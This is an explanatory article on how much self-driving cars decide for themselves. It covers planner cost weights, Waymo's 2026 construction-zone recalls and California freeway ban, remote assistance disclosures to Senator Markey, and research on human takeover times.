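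If an engineer doubles the weight on delay, the penalty is 27 for waiting, 24 for crossing and 25 for requesting help, so the taxi now crosses the line even though nothing on the street has changed. At a delay weight between about 1.33 and 1.8, the taxi requests help.

A different estimate can also change the choice. With the delay weight at 2, suppose the software detects the cyclist and raises the risk of crossing from 2 points to 3. Crossing then has a total penalty of 29, so the taxi requests help instead. This time the result changed because of what the software detected on the street, rather than because a person chose a different weight.

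Nobody at the company chose to pass this van, so in that sense the decision to cross is the software's, like a chess program's move. But the weights determine how much risk the car accepts to save time. At the original setting, one point of risk counted as much as five points of delay, and after the change it counts as much as two and a half. How much extra danger to a cyclist is acceptable to save a passenger time is an ethical question, and people answered it before the trip when they set the weights. They may not have noticed, since an engineer could double the weight on delay after complaints about slow rides without thinking about cyclists.

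Engineers can forbid some trades between safety and time. Daniel Dauner and colleagues (2023) built a mostly rule-based planner that won a competition against learned ones. It simulated 15 candidate trajectories, made from five target speeds and three sideways positions, and multiplied a candidate's score by zero if it led to a collision for which the car was at fault, so no saving of time could make up for the collision. This works for a collision that the simulation clearly predicts. Engineers must still decide how much risk to accept in exchange for saving time, because every real manoeuvre has some chance of ending badly and a car that accepted no risk could not drive at all.

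A learned planner may have no weight to look up, because its priorities come from the drivers it imitated and from what its training rewarded or penalised. Elluswamy presents this as an advantage, since the network learns values from people. But people also speed and tailgate, so somebody has to decide which driving to copy. Since late 2025, Tesla has let its customers share in this choice by picking a driving profile, from the slow "Sloth" to the fast "Mad Max", which changes how fast the car drives and how readily it changes lanes.

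### Waymo's freeway construction zones

Waymo's recalls in 2026 offer a rare view of this kind of choice going wrong on real roads. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA and describe the cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's explanation of how its taxis drove at speed into construction zones on freeways (motorways). The June recall covered all 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel.

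Waymo gave two possible causes: "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and "failing to recognize the construction zone". These belong to different steps of the loop. In the first, the software may have detected the cones but ranked something else above them. In the second, it has a wrong estimate of the situation and may choose sensibly given that estimate.

On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo taxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo said that they had not recognised the signs. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo's filing joins the two causes for these seven with "and/or", so it is unclear which applied to which car.

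A self-driving car's choice of manoeuvre can depend on the penalty its software assigns to each hazard. Suppose a lorry ahead brakes hard and the next lane is empty apart from a row of cones. If the software gives a high penalty to a rear-end collision and a low one to passing between cones, it may choose to move over rather than brake. That low penalty might be reasonable for swerving around a stray cone on an ordinary road, but it is dangerous when there are workers behind the cones.

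Waymo addressed both causes by changing the software to recognise construction zones better and to give them more appropriate priority over other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in such a zone, so the car no longer has to be sure before acting cautiously. Waymo also changed the car's response to emergency vehicles and the use of remote help. It began updating the fleet on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

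### The November incidents and California's ban

The problem came back in the autumn. AutoSpies, a car-news site, reports that Waymo listed eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. It puts the resulting recall at 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that the 9 November incidents came only days after a change meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Wilkins also attributes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, but the link leads to the recall filing.

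A different kind of failure happened on 6 November, when a driverless Waymo tried to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Highway patrol officers were driving slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back while others cleared debris. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, several officers used their vehicles to block the Waymo, which then stayed back with the other traffic. Software that treats the patrol cars as slow vehicles would naturally try to overtake them, but whether that happened here is not public.

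Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November. The department said the vehicles "pose an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It cited the traffic break and a case in which three taxis entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The DMV noted that these incidents happened after an earlier restriction and after the corrections Waymo made after May.

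Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving. It also paused freeway trips in its other markets. Its taxis continued to make over half a million trips a week on surface streets, according to CBS News. The restriction is to remain until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

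Waymo filed the recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported the next day that the company was still working on a remedy. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* said freeway driving was on hold until the software improved.

Koopman has suggested that a deeper cause may be Waymo's move to end-to-end AI. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* reports that he told The Verge Waymo had been stumbling over subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since that move. A system that learns from examples can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual setting. This fits the incidents and would explain why correcting the behaviour in June did not prevent similar errors in October. But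 Waymo has not confirmed this explanation, and its vehicles also had trouble with cones when its software was more modular. In May 2021, a Waymo van in Chandler, Arizona, got stuck near a row of cones and then drove away from the crew sent to rescue it.

Speed is at least part of the explanation. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 6 metres from 30 km/h and about 64 metres from 100 km/h, not counting reaction time. Waiting for a remote answer, the third option behind the van, is also much less useful at high speed. A taxi travelling at 100 km/h covers almost 280 metres in ten seconds, so it may already be among the workers when the answer arrives.

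### Losing sight of a police officer

Waymo's other November recall involved a taxi that correctly stopped for an officer but then moved forward too soon. On 8 May the taxi reached a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies's account of Waymo's filing, the taxi stopped when an officer signalled, but crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the taxi moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

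A human driver knows that an officer's signal to stop still applies when a bus blocks the view, but software has to be programmed or trained to treat it that way. The tracker may have dropped the officer from its list once the sensors could no longer detect them. Or it may have kept the officer but not the signal, so that the planner had a record of a person in the road but no reason to wait. The planner may also have still had the signal but given it less weight as time passed. The account of the filing does not identify which of these occurred, and each would need a different repair.

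The quality of the decision here depends partly on memory, so it can't be judged from a single image of the junction. A tester who gave the software only the last image before the car moved might well conclude that setting off was correct. The earlier recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) also concerned how long a stop should last, because the taxis stopped for school buses and then set off again too soon.

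Waymo finished updating its cars for hand signals on 6 November, according to The Straits Times. During the traffic break on Interstate 280 that same day, officers gave the instruction with moving patrol cars instead of their hands.

### A supervised car and a driverless taxi

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Waymo's taxis choose among much the same manoeuvres, so most of the five questions have similar answers for both.

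In each case the user chooses the destination, and the company sets the objective through training examples, penalties and rules. The Tesla driver also has some influence through the driving profile. Regulators can forbid whole classes of road, as California did.

A self-driving car's options include changing lanes, choosing a speed, accepting a gap in traffic and waiting. On a busy street, it has far more freedom than a parking assistant, and some of its choices affect people who never agreed to take part. A driverless taxi also makes a few decisions that a supervised car can leave to its driver, such as where to pull over after a fault.

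A learned function mostly determines which manoeuvre Waymo's and Tesla's cars make. Waymo describes a separate layer that validates the trajectory. Tesla tells customers to rely mainly on the driver as a check.

Teslas and driverless taxis differ most in who can veto a manoeuvre. A Tesla driver can brake or steer at any moment if they see a mistake coming. A taxi passenger can ask the car to pull over but can't take the wheel, and remote staff mainly answer questions that the software sends. On Interstate 280, the officers who put their patrol cars in the way had the effective veto. Five days later, the DMV's veto took effect on every freeway in California.

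When the supervised car reaches the limit of the conditions it is designed for, it is supposed to hand over to its driver, while the taxi has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Both responses depend on the system detecting that limit. The taxis in Phoenix had passed the closure signs and were driving at speed through a construction zone, which their software treated as an ordinary stretch of freeway.

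## Measuring how much remote human help a driverless car needs

A driverless taxi may get help from a remote worker. SAE's levels of driving automation don't measure this help, so anyone judging how much the car decides for itself has to find out what the worker does and how often.

### Assistance, driving and monitoring from a distance

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defined two of these jobs in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a remote assistant gives information or advice to help a car continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage, while a remote driver does part or all of the real-time driving. In a third job, continuous monitoring, a person watches one or more cars and steps in when they notice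 a mistake.

Remote driving has the simplest effect on a claim of autonomy. While it lasts, the person chooses the car's movements and the software doesn't.

Remote monitoring can change a car's SAE level even if the person monitoring never touches the controls. If safety depends on that person noticing the software's mistakes, the car is at Level 2, just as it would be if they were supervising from the driver's seat.

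Assistance is harder to judge because it can be anything from a fact to an approval. If a person answers a query from the taxi behind the double-parked van by confirming that the van's driver has left, the software still has to choose between waiting and passing. But if the taxi proposes to cross the double line and waits for permission, a person has to confirm the decision, so the taxi isn't autonomous under the working definition, even though it might steer round the van in exactly the same way as in the first case.

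### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles and asked how their remote staff work. Six of them replied that their staff never drive the vehicles.

Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, gave a typical description of remote help in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). It said that its staff can only suggest actions, for example at an unusual road closure, and that the lorry follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the lorry should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

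Waymo's agents also give advice only when a car requests it. Their tasks range from checking whether a car is occupied to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and the car's software can reject their suggestions. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo has also built a tool for moving a stopped car out of a lane on a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it reaches the shoulder. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training.

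At May Mobility and Motional, remote staff can approve a plan the vehicle proposes. May Mobility's agents do this when the plan would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. A Motional car in an unfamiliar situation stops and sends a description of the scene and a plan, which the agent can approve or replace. Both companies say the software checks the road again before the vehicle moves. This makes the manoeuvre safer, but a person has still helped choose it.

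Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, was the exception. Its remote staff can change a car's path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, or take direct control. Tesla describes direct control in its letter as a last resort for moving a car that may be in a bad position without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services. The operator can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the car to 10 mph.

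Markey also asked how often remote staff help, and how often their input changes a vehicle's plan. None of the seven companies disclosed either figure. Aurora said only that the frequency varies. May Mobility said the figures could mislead because companies count differently. Waymo called its data a trade secret, and Tesla did not answer the question in its letter.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. The share fell because its cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. This suggests progress on obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

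### Markey's criticisms and the companies' replies

Senator Edward J. Markey accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency" in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office. He argues that a car that often needs human guidance is less autonomous than its maker claims, even if nobody steers it remotely, and that the public can't judge the claim without knowing how often the car needs help. He asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

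Waymo replied in its letter that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software. According to the company, its cars request more context even when they could confidently proceed, and they keep working on the question while they wait. The "vast majority" of requests are resolved before an agent answers. Waymo also said that requests per mile have fallen significantly over time.

This is a fair objection to counting requests, but it doesn't justify withholding everything. Waymo could publish how many answers its cars used, which would leave out the requests that resolved themselves. Cruise disclosed more in November 2023, shortly after California suspended its permits. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that remote staff assisted its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time, and the company told CNBC that a session began about once every four to five miles.

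In his report, Markey also criticises delays in the connection. Companies reported one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance.

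Network delay matters much more for remote control than for remote assistance. A car under remote control at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, before the operator has seen the obstacle. Tesla, the only company of the seven that allows remote control, gave no figure for its delay. A request for assistance takes seconds to answer, and most of that must be the time a person needs to look and respond. A tenth of a second more or less on the network makes little difference, and the software has to check that the answer still fits the scene in any case.

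The companies also say that their vehicles can stop safely without remote help if the connection fails. In his report, Markey takes such a stop as a sign of dependence, since a car that has to pull over is no longer completing its trip. Both points can be true, because a Level 4 system has to stop safely by itself but doesn't have to reach the passenger's destination.

### The limit set by staffing

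Waymo has published enough data to calculate the limit on how often its remote staff could help. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over 4 million miles a week.

1. A week has 168 hours, so 70 agents provide 70 × 168 = 11,760 agent-hours.
2. Dividing 4 million miles by 11,760 gives about 340 miles per agent-hour.
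3. If every answer took 30 seconds and agents never paused, each could give 120 answers an hour.
4. Dividing 340 by 120 gives one answer every 2.8 miles.

Agents could therefore have answered about 1.4 million requests a week, or three to four for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. The true number must be lower, because people take breaks and some of the 70 handle collisions, towing and calls from the police. But the result also depends on how long an answer takes, which Waymo gives only as seconds:

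| Average time per answer | Share of working time spent answering | Shortest possible average distance between answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100% | 0.9 miles |
| 30 seconds | 100% | 2.8 miles |
| 30 seconds | 25% | 11 miles |
| 2 minutes | 25% | 45 miles |

The number of agents on staff limits how often they can answer requests, but it does not show that help is rare. The same 70 people could have covered Waymo's cars whether the cars received advice as often as Cruise's did in 2023 or a hundred times less often. The number of requests could also be much higher than the number agents can answer, because a request that resolves itself takes no agent's time.

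The same figures are better evidence against remote driving. At an average speed of 15 mph, the whole team of agents could have driven at most about 4 per cent of the fleet's miles, even if they had done nothing else. Close monitoring is just as implausible, because at that speed an average of about 1,600 cars would be on the road at once, or 23 for each agent.

Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* took the ratio of cars to remote agents as support for Waymo's claim that its software is in control the vast majority of the time. The ratio does support that claim, but it doesn't show how much advice the software needs to stay in control. Futurism noted that it was still unknown how often the cars get help.

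Waymo's service has also grown since February. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 rides in September in California alone, or about 357,000 a week. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, each would be covering many more miles than before, but it may have hired more agents.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a remote agent's answer led a Waymo car to break the law. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus in Austin had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped. The empty Waymo, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop.

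NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

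In his report, Markey uses the case to challenge the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice. He also makes a much weaker point by asking whether the agent had an American driving licence. The agent probably did, because the agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines and this one did not.

A car can check a suggested path against its sensors and refuse it if a cyclist is in the way. It is harder to refuse an answer to a question that the car asked because it was unsure. Suppose the software thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the signals were active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

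$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.02}{0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.98} \approx 0.045$$

These numbers are invented, but they show how a sensible way of combining evidence can let one agent's wrong answer outweigh the car's correct initial judgment. To prevent this, engineers could require a second agent's opinion, or make the car wait until the stop arms fold, regardless of what anyone tells it.

Earlier cases in Austin had looked much the same from the street, but a software error caused them. Waymo told NHTSA in December 2025 that an August software release had changed how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved them off to clear its path. On 12 January, by contrast, the software had stopped correctly, and a person supplied the wrong information.

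A count of illegal passes does not separate the two causes, though they require different repairs. By late January the Austin school district had documented 23 passes, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Waymo said that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, as Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

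NHTSA returned to the subject on 9 November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency is examining whether Waymo's software fix worked, because most of the incidents happened after the company said it had finished installing the fix.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January, eleven days after the pass in Austin, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a queueing car and run into the road in front of it. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in the opposite lane. It braked, but its front right corner struck her. She reported minor injuries.

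The software did all the emergency braking. At 17 mph a car covers 7.6 metres a second, so the collision would have been over before a remote agent could read a question. Waymo says it doesn't design remote assistance for avoiding collisions. An agent in Novi became involved only after the collision, calling 911 and later directing the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

Waymo said that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before the impact. According to Blad, Waymo's model of a fully attentive human driver predicts an impact at about 14 mph. That comparison is useful evidence about braking, but it starts both drivers in the same situation, so it doesn't show whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly there. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, and NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and double-parked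 vehicles nearby. Its investigation covers how the car is meant to behave around schools at such times.

The two January incidents would look very different in a record of remote help. In Santa Monica, a person gave the car directions, but only after the software had made the decisions that affected the child. In Austin, a person contributed a single word, which determined what the car did.

### The San Francisco power cut

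Remote help can also be scarce when cars need it most. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's taxis blocked streets. The California Assembly Transportation Committee reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and the company left one call on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the taxis leave the streets.

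Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from an agent. They had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

With the earlier staffing figures, this can happen quickly. Seventy agents who take 30 seconds per answer can handle 140 requests a minute. If 500 cars each ask for help every two minutes, 250 requests arrive each minute, and the queue grows by 110 a minute. After ten minutes, 1,100 requests are waiting, which is nearly eight minutes of work even if no more arrive. Yet two hours at that rate would add only 30,000 requests, or about one for every 130 miles the fleet drove in a week, so a weekly average would hardly show the surge.

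Even if most driverless cars need no human help on most days, many might need it at the same time. A fleet is more vulnerable to this than a group of human drivers because every car runs the same software and has trouble with the same situations. Waymo has since updated its cars to better handle traffic lights that have lost power.

### Tesla's crashes under remote control

A remote operator who takes over the driving completely can also make mistakes. Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA include two low-speed collisions in Austin while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025 an operator drove a robotaxi over a kerb and into a metal fence at about 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator hit a temporary construction barricade at about 9 mph.

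Both speeds were within Tesla's limit of 10 mph, which probably kept the damage small. Two crashes are too few to show how risky remote driving is, especially since Tesla hasn't said how often its operators do it. But they show that a robotaxi's crash record can include mistakes its software didn't make. The software had still failed to continue by itself, since Tesla allows remote driving only after other kinds of help haven't worked.

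### How each measure can mislead

For years the best-known measure was the disengagement count. California required companies with testing permits to report each time they had to switch off the self-driving software because of a fault, or because safety required a test driver to take over. The count depended heavily on the roads and the driver. A company could lower it without improving its software by testing on quiet suburban streets instead of downtown, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

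Disengagement reports also missed remote assistance, because a car's software stays switched on while it receives advice. They did not cover cars operating under a deployment permit, which Waymo needs for its commercial service, so they provided almost no information about the driverless taxis that the public uses.

Requests per mile are a better measure of how much help a car needs, but a cautious car makes more requests than a reckless one. The Waymos that drove past closure signs in Phoenix did not recognise them, so their software detected nothing that required help. A company could also lower its rate simply by driving more on freeways, where a car covers many miles between unusual situations, or by letting its cars wait longer before requesting help.

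Markey also asked for the share of requests that change the car's plan, which excludes the precautionary questions. But this share falls if a company adds routine checks, such as asking whether a passenger has left a door open. It also leaves out cases where an agent approves a plan exactly as the car proposed it, although the car might have stayed where it was without the answer.

How often a fleet asks for help and what share of those requests change the car's plan mean little separately. Suppose one fleet asks every 5 miles and 10 per cent of its requests change the plan, while another asks every 20 miles and 40 per cent do. The first makes 200 requests per thousand miles and the second makes 50, but people change the plan 20 times in both. Publishing the number of plan changes per thousand miles would be more informative than publishing either figure alone, provided the company also counted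 approvals that a car could not proceed without.

The number of cars per agent is simple to calculate but easy to misread. Waymo's February figures give about 43, but that includes parked and charging cars and leaves out the people who go to a stuck car and move it by hand. The ratio may also improve because a company has made its agents faster or let its cars wait longer for them, neither of which makes the cars more autonomous.

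Crash rates measure how safe the service is, not how much remote help its cars need. In its February letter, Waymo reported that over its first 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on how well the human drivers' roads and conditions match those of its cars. But the comparison covers a great deal of driving and is substantial evidence that the service as a whole is safer than average human driving in those places.

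That service includes the remote agents. If they had answered a question at every junction, the crash rate might have been just as low, but much less of that safety would have been due to the software. A low average crash rate also doesn't rule out a serious weakness in one setting. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 despite the company's claim, reported by Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that they crash far less than people do.

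The most direct test would be to count the trips a car could finish if nobody answered its requests for help. A company could estimate this from its records by checking, for each answer that a car used, whether the software later had enough information to continue by itself. The estimate would be imperfect, because nobody can know what a car would have done without the answer, but it would still measure dependence on people more directly than any of the figures above.

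### What California requires companies to report

California dropped disengagement reports in April 2026. The DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports had not provided meaningful information about safety, because they mixed real failures with precautionary and routine interventions. Companies and others who commented on the draft had asked for a narrower measure. The industry had an interest in the change, but its complaint about the old count was justified.

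Companies now report these instead:

- the total miles their vehicles drive
- system failures in which a test driver had to take over
- hard braking on faster roads, if the vehicle has a testing permit
- immobilisations, which are stops in a traffic lane that end only when someone retrieves the car or a person drives it, on the spot or remotely

Companies must also report crashes under every type of permit. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company applying to deploy Level 4 vehicles must submit similar data from its testing, including a report on immobilisations over the previous 12 months. Neither set of data includes how many times cars requested remote assistance or how many of the answers changed what a car did.

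The immobilisation reports will be useful for the worst cases. Each must state how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at the same time. But a car that waits ten minutes for an agent's answer and then drives away by itself does not count as immobilised. The committee says that Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips after the San Francisco power cut, so many of the 1,593 stops might not have appeared in these reports.

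California has been stricter about the remote helpers themselves. Remote assistants and remote drivers must have training and a valid driving licence, though the DMV accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can keep its agents in the Philippines. Since 1 July 2026, companies must also answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds, with staff who know what the car is doing. From 2028, another law will allow local penalties, with fines of up to $10,000, when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

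## Testing whether a human supervisor can take over

A remote agent usually responds to a single request from a car that has slowed or stopped. A supervisor on board, such as an airline pilot or the driver of a Level 2 car, may have to notice a mistake unprompted and correct it at full speed. If the supervisor can't do that in time, the software has sole control for those seconds, whatever its level of autonomy.

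### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who consider human operators unreliable automate every task they can and leave the operators the rest. Canellas and Haga make much the same complaint about "leftover allocation" in Level 2 cars.

One task left to the human operator is taking over when something goes wrong. Manual skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may handle the controls like a beginner. The process is also likely to be in an unusual state at that moment, so the operator needs more skill than normal.

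The operator also needs to know what is going on at that moment. Researchers now call this situation awareness, which means perceiving what is nearby, understanding it and anticipating what it will do next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to act at once has no time for this.

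The other task left to the human is watching for faults. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, an autopilot may hold the wings level as one side of the aircraft gets heavier, and disconnect only when the aircraft has become hard to fly.

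Better automation doesn't remove these problems. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice at work.

### Routine performance and performance after a failure

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues tested this trade-off by combining the results of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a machine as more automated if it did more of any of the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens rate separately, or if it took on a later function in the sequence from acquiring information to acting.

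The experiments measured very different things, so the researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau. This statistic is +1 if the more automated condition had the higher score in every pair of conditions, −1 if it had the lower score in every pair, and 0 if there is no overall pattern.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
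| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally went with better routine performance and worse performance when a person suddenly had to take over manually. The pattern was strongest in experiments that compared a machine that only analyses information with one that also selects the action. There, the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure, although the second figure seems to rest on very few experiments. A Level 2 car belongs to the second type, which had the worse results after a failure, because it selects the steering and speed itself. A system that only warns of a vehicle in the next lane belongs to the first type because it leaves the choice to the driver.

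A tau of −0.34 describes the direction of an effect but not its size, so it can't predict how many more mistakes a driver will make. All but four of the experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex workplace, which produces behaviour that simple tasks don't. The results are good evidence that the trade-off exists, but a designer would still have to test a particular car or cockpit.

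### The distance a car covers during a takeover

For cars, researchers usually measure how quickly the driver takes over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds.

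Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h (30.6 metres per second) when a stationary lorry comes into view 150 metres ahead. The software does nothing, and the driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared after taking over.

1. In 2.72 seconds the car travels 2.72 × 30.6 = 83.2 metres.
2. That leaves 66.8 metres for braking.
3. Stopping from this speed takes $30.6^2/(2 \times 6)$ = 78 metres, so the car can't stop in time.
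4. It reaches the lorry at $\sqrt{30.6^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 66.8}$ = 11.6 metres per second, or about 42 km/h.

The same calculation with other averages from Zhang and colleagues gives very different outcomes:

| Takeover time | Distance before the driver acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.14 seconds (Level 2 systems) | 65 metres | Stops about 6 metres short |
| 2.72 seconds (all conditions) | 83 metres | Hits the lorry at 42 km/h |
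| 3.61 seconds (driver holding a device) | 110 metres | Hits the lorry at 77 km/h |

Drivers respond faster when the situation is more urgent. In the most urgent situations they took 2.25 seconds on average, which would be just enough here. They were also about one second faster at their second takeover in the same experiment. The averages therefore make drivers look faster than they would be on a real road, where they may not have had a takeover for months.

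A more serious problem is that averages hide the slowest people, who are the most likely to crash. The reported averages also omit participants who never responded. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment in which young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. A driver one standard deviation slower would need 5.4 seconds, by which time the car in the example would already have hit the lorry at 110 km/h.

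Nearly all of these times come from simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated a much shorter average, 1.14 seconds, from 1,143 takeovers in real cars that four manufacturers reported. They take this as a sign that simulator results may not apply on the road. But such company records usually describe trained test drivers who expect the car to make mistakes, so they are probably a poor guide to how quickly an owner driving home from work would take over.

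Sekadakis and Yannis (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times went with harsher braking and steering, more weaving and somewhat more crashes. The most dangerous situations also tend to force the quickest reactions, so this doesn't mean that drivers should react slowly. They also found longer takeover times with urgent requests and shorter ones in heavy traffic, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on both points. A designer therefore can't simply add a standard correction for each condition.

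### Takeovers on real roads

Drivers of Level 2 cars often step in without any request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers. They studied 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, leaving out planned turns and lane changes. In 65.6 per cent of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged, so most had evidently noticed something for themselves.

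The danger often continued after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to meet at their current speeds. In 78.5 per cent of cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the handover than it had in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the handover, because braking takes time to build up.

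This is encouraging evidence that many drivers do supervise, but these drivers were not typical. The recordings came from users of openpilot, an open-source driving system that owners add to their cars, and they probably know more than most drivers about what the software can't do. A collection of takeovers also can't include the times when a driver should have taken over and didn't.

A simulator can deliberately create situations in which the driver must take over. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers through six failures each. In each one, the car failed to recognise a hazard or planned a path into it, and gave no warning. Some hazards were in plain view, such as a construction zone, and others were hidden, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. A quarter of the drivers had an ordinary view of the road. For the rest, a display on the windscreen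 drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, showed its planned path, or did both.

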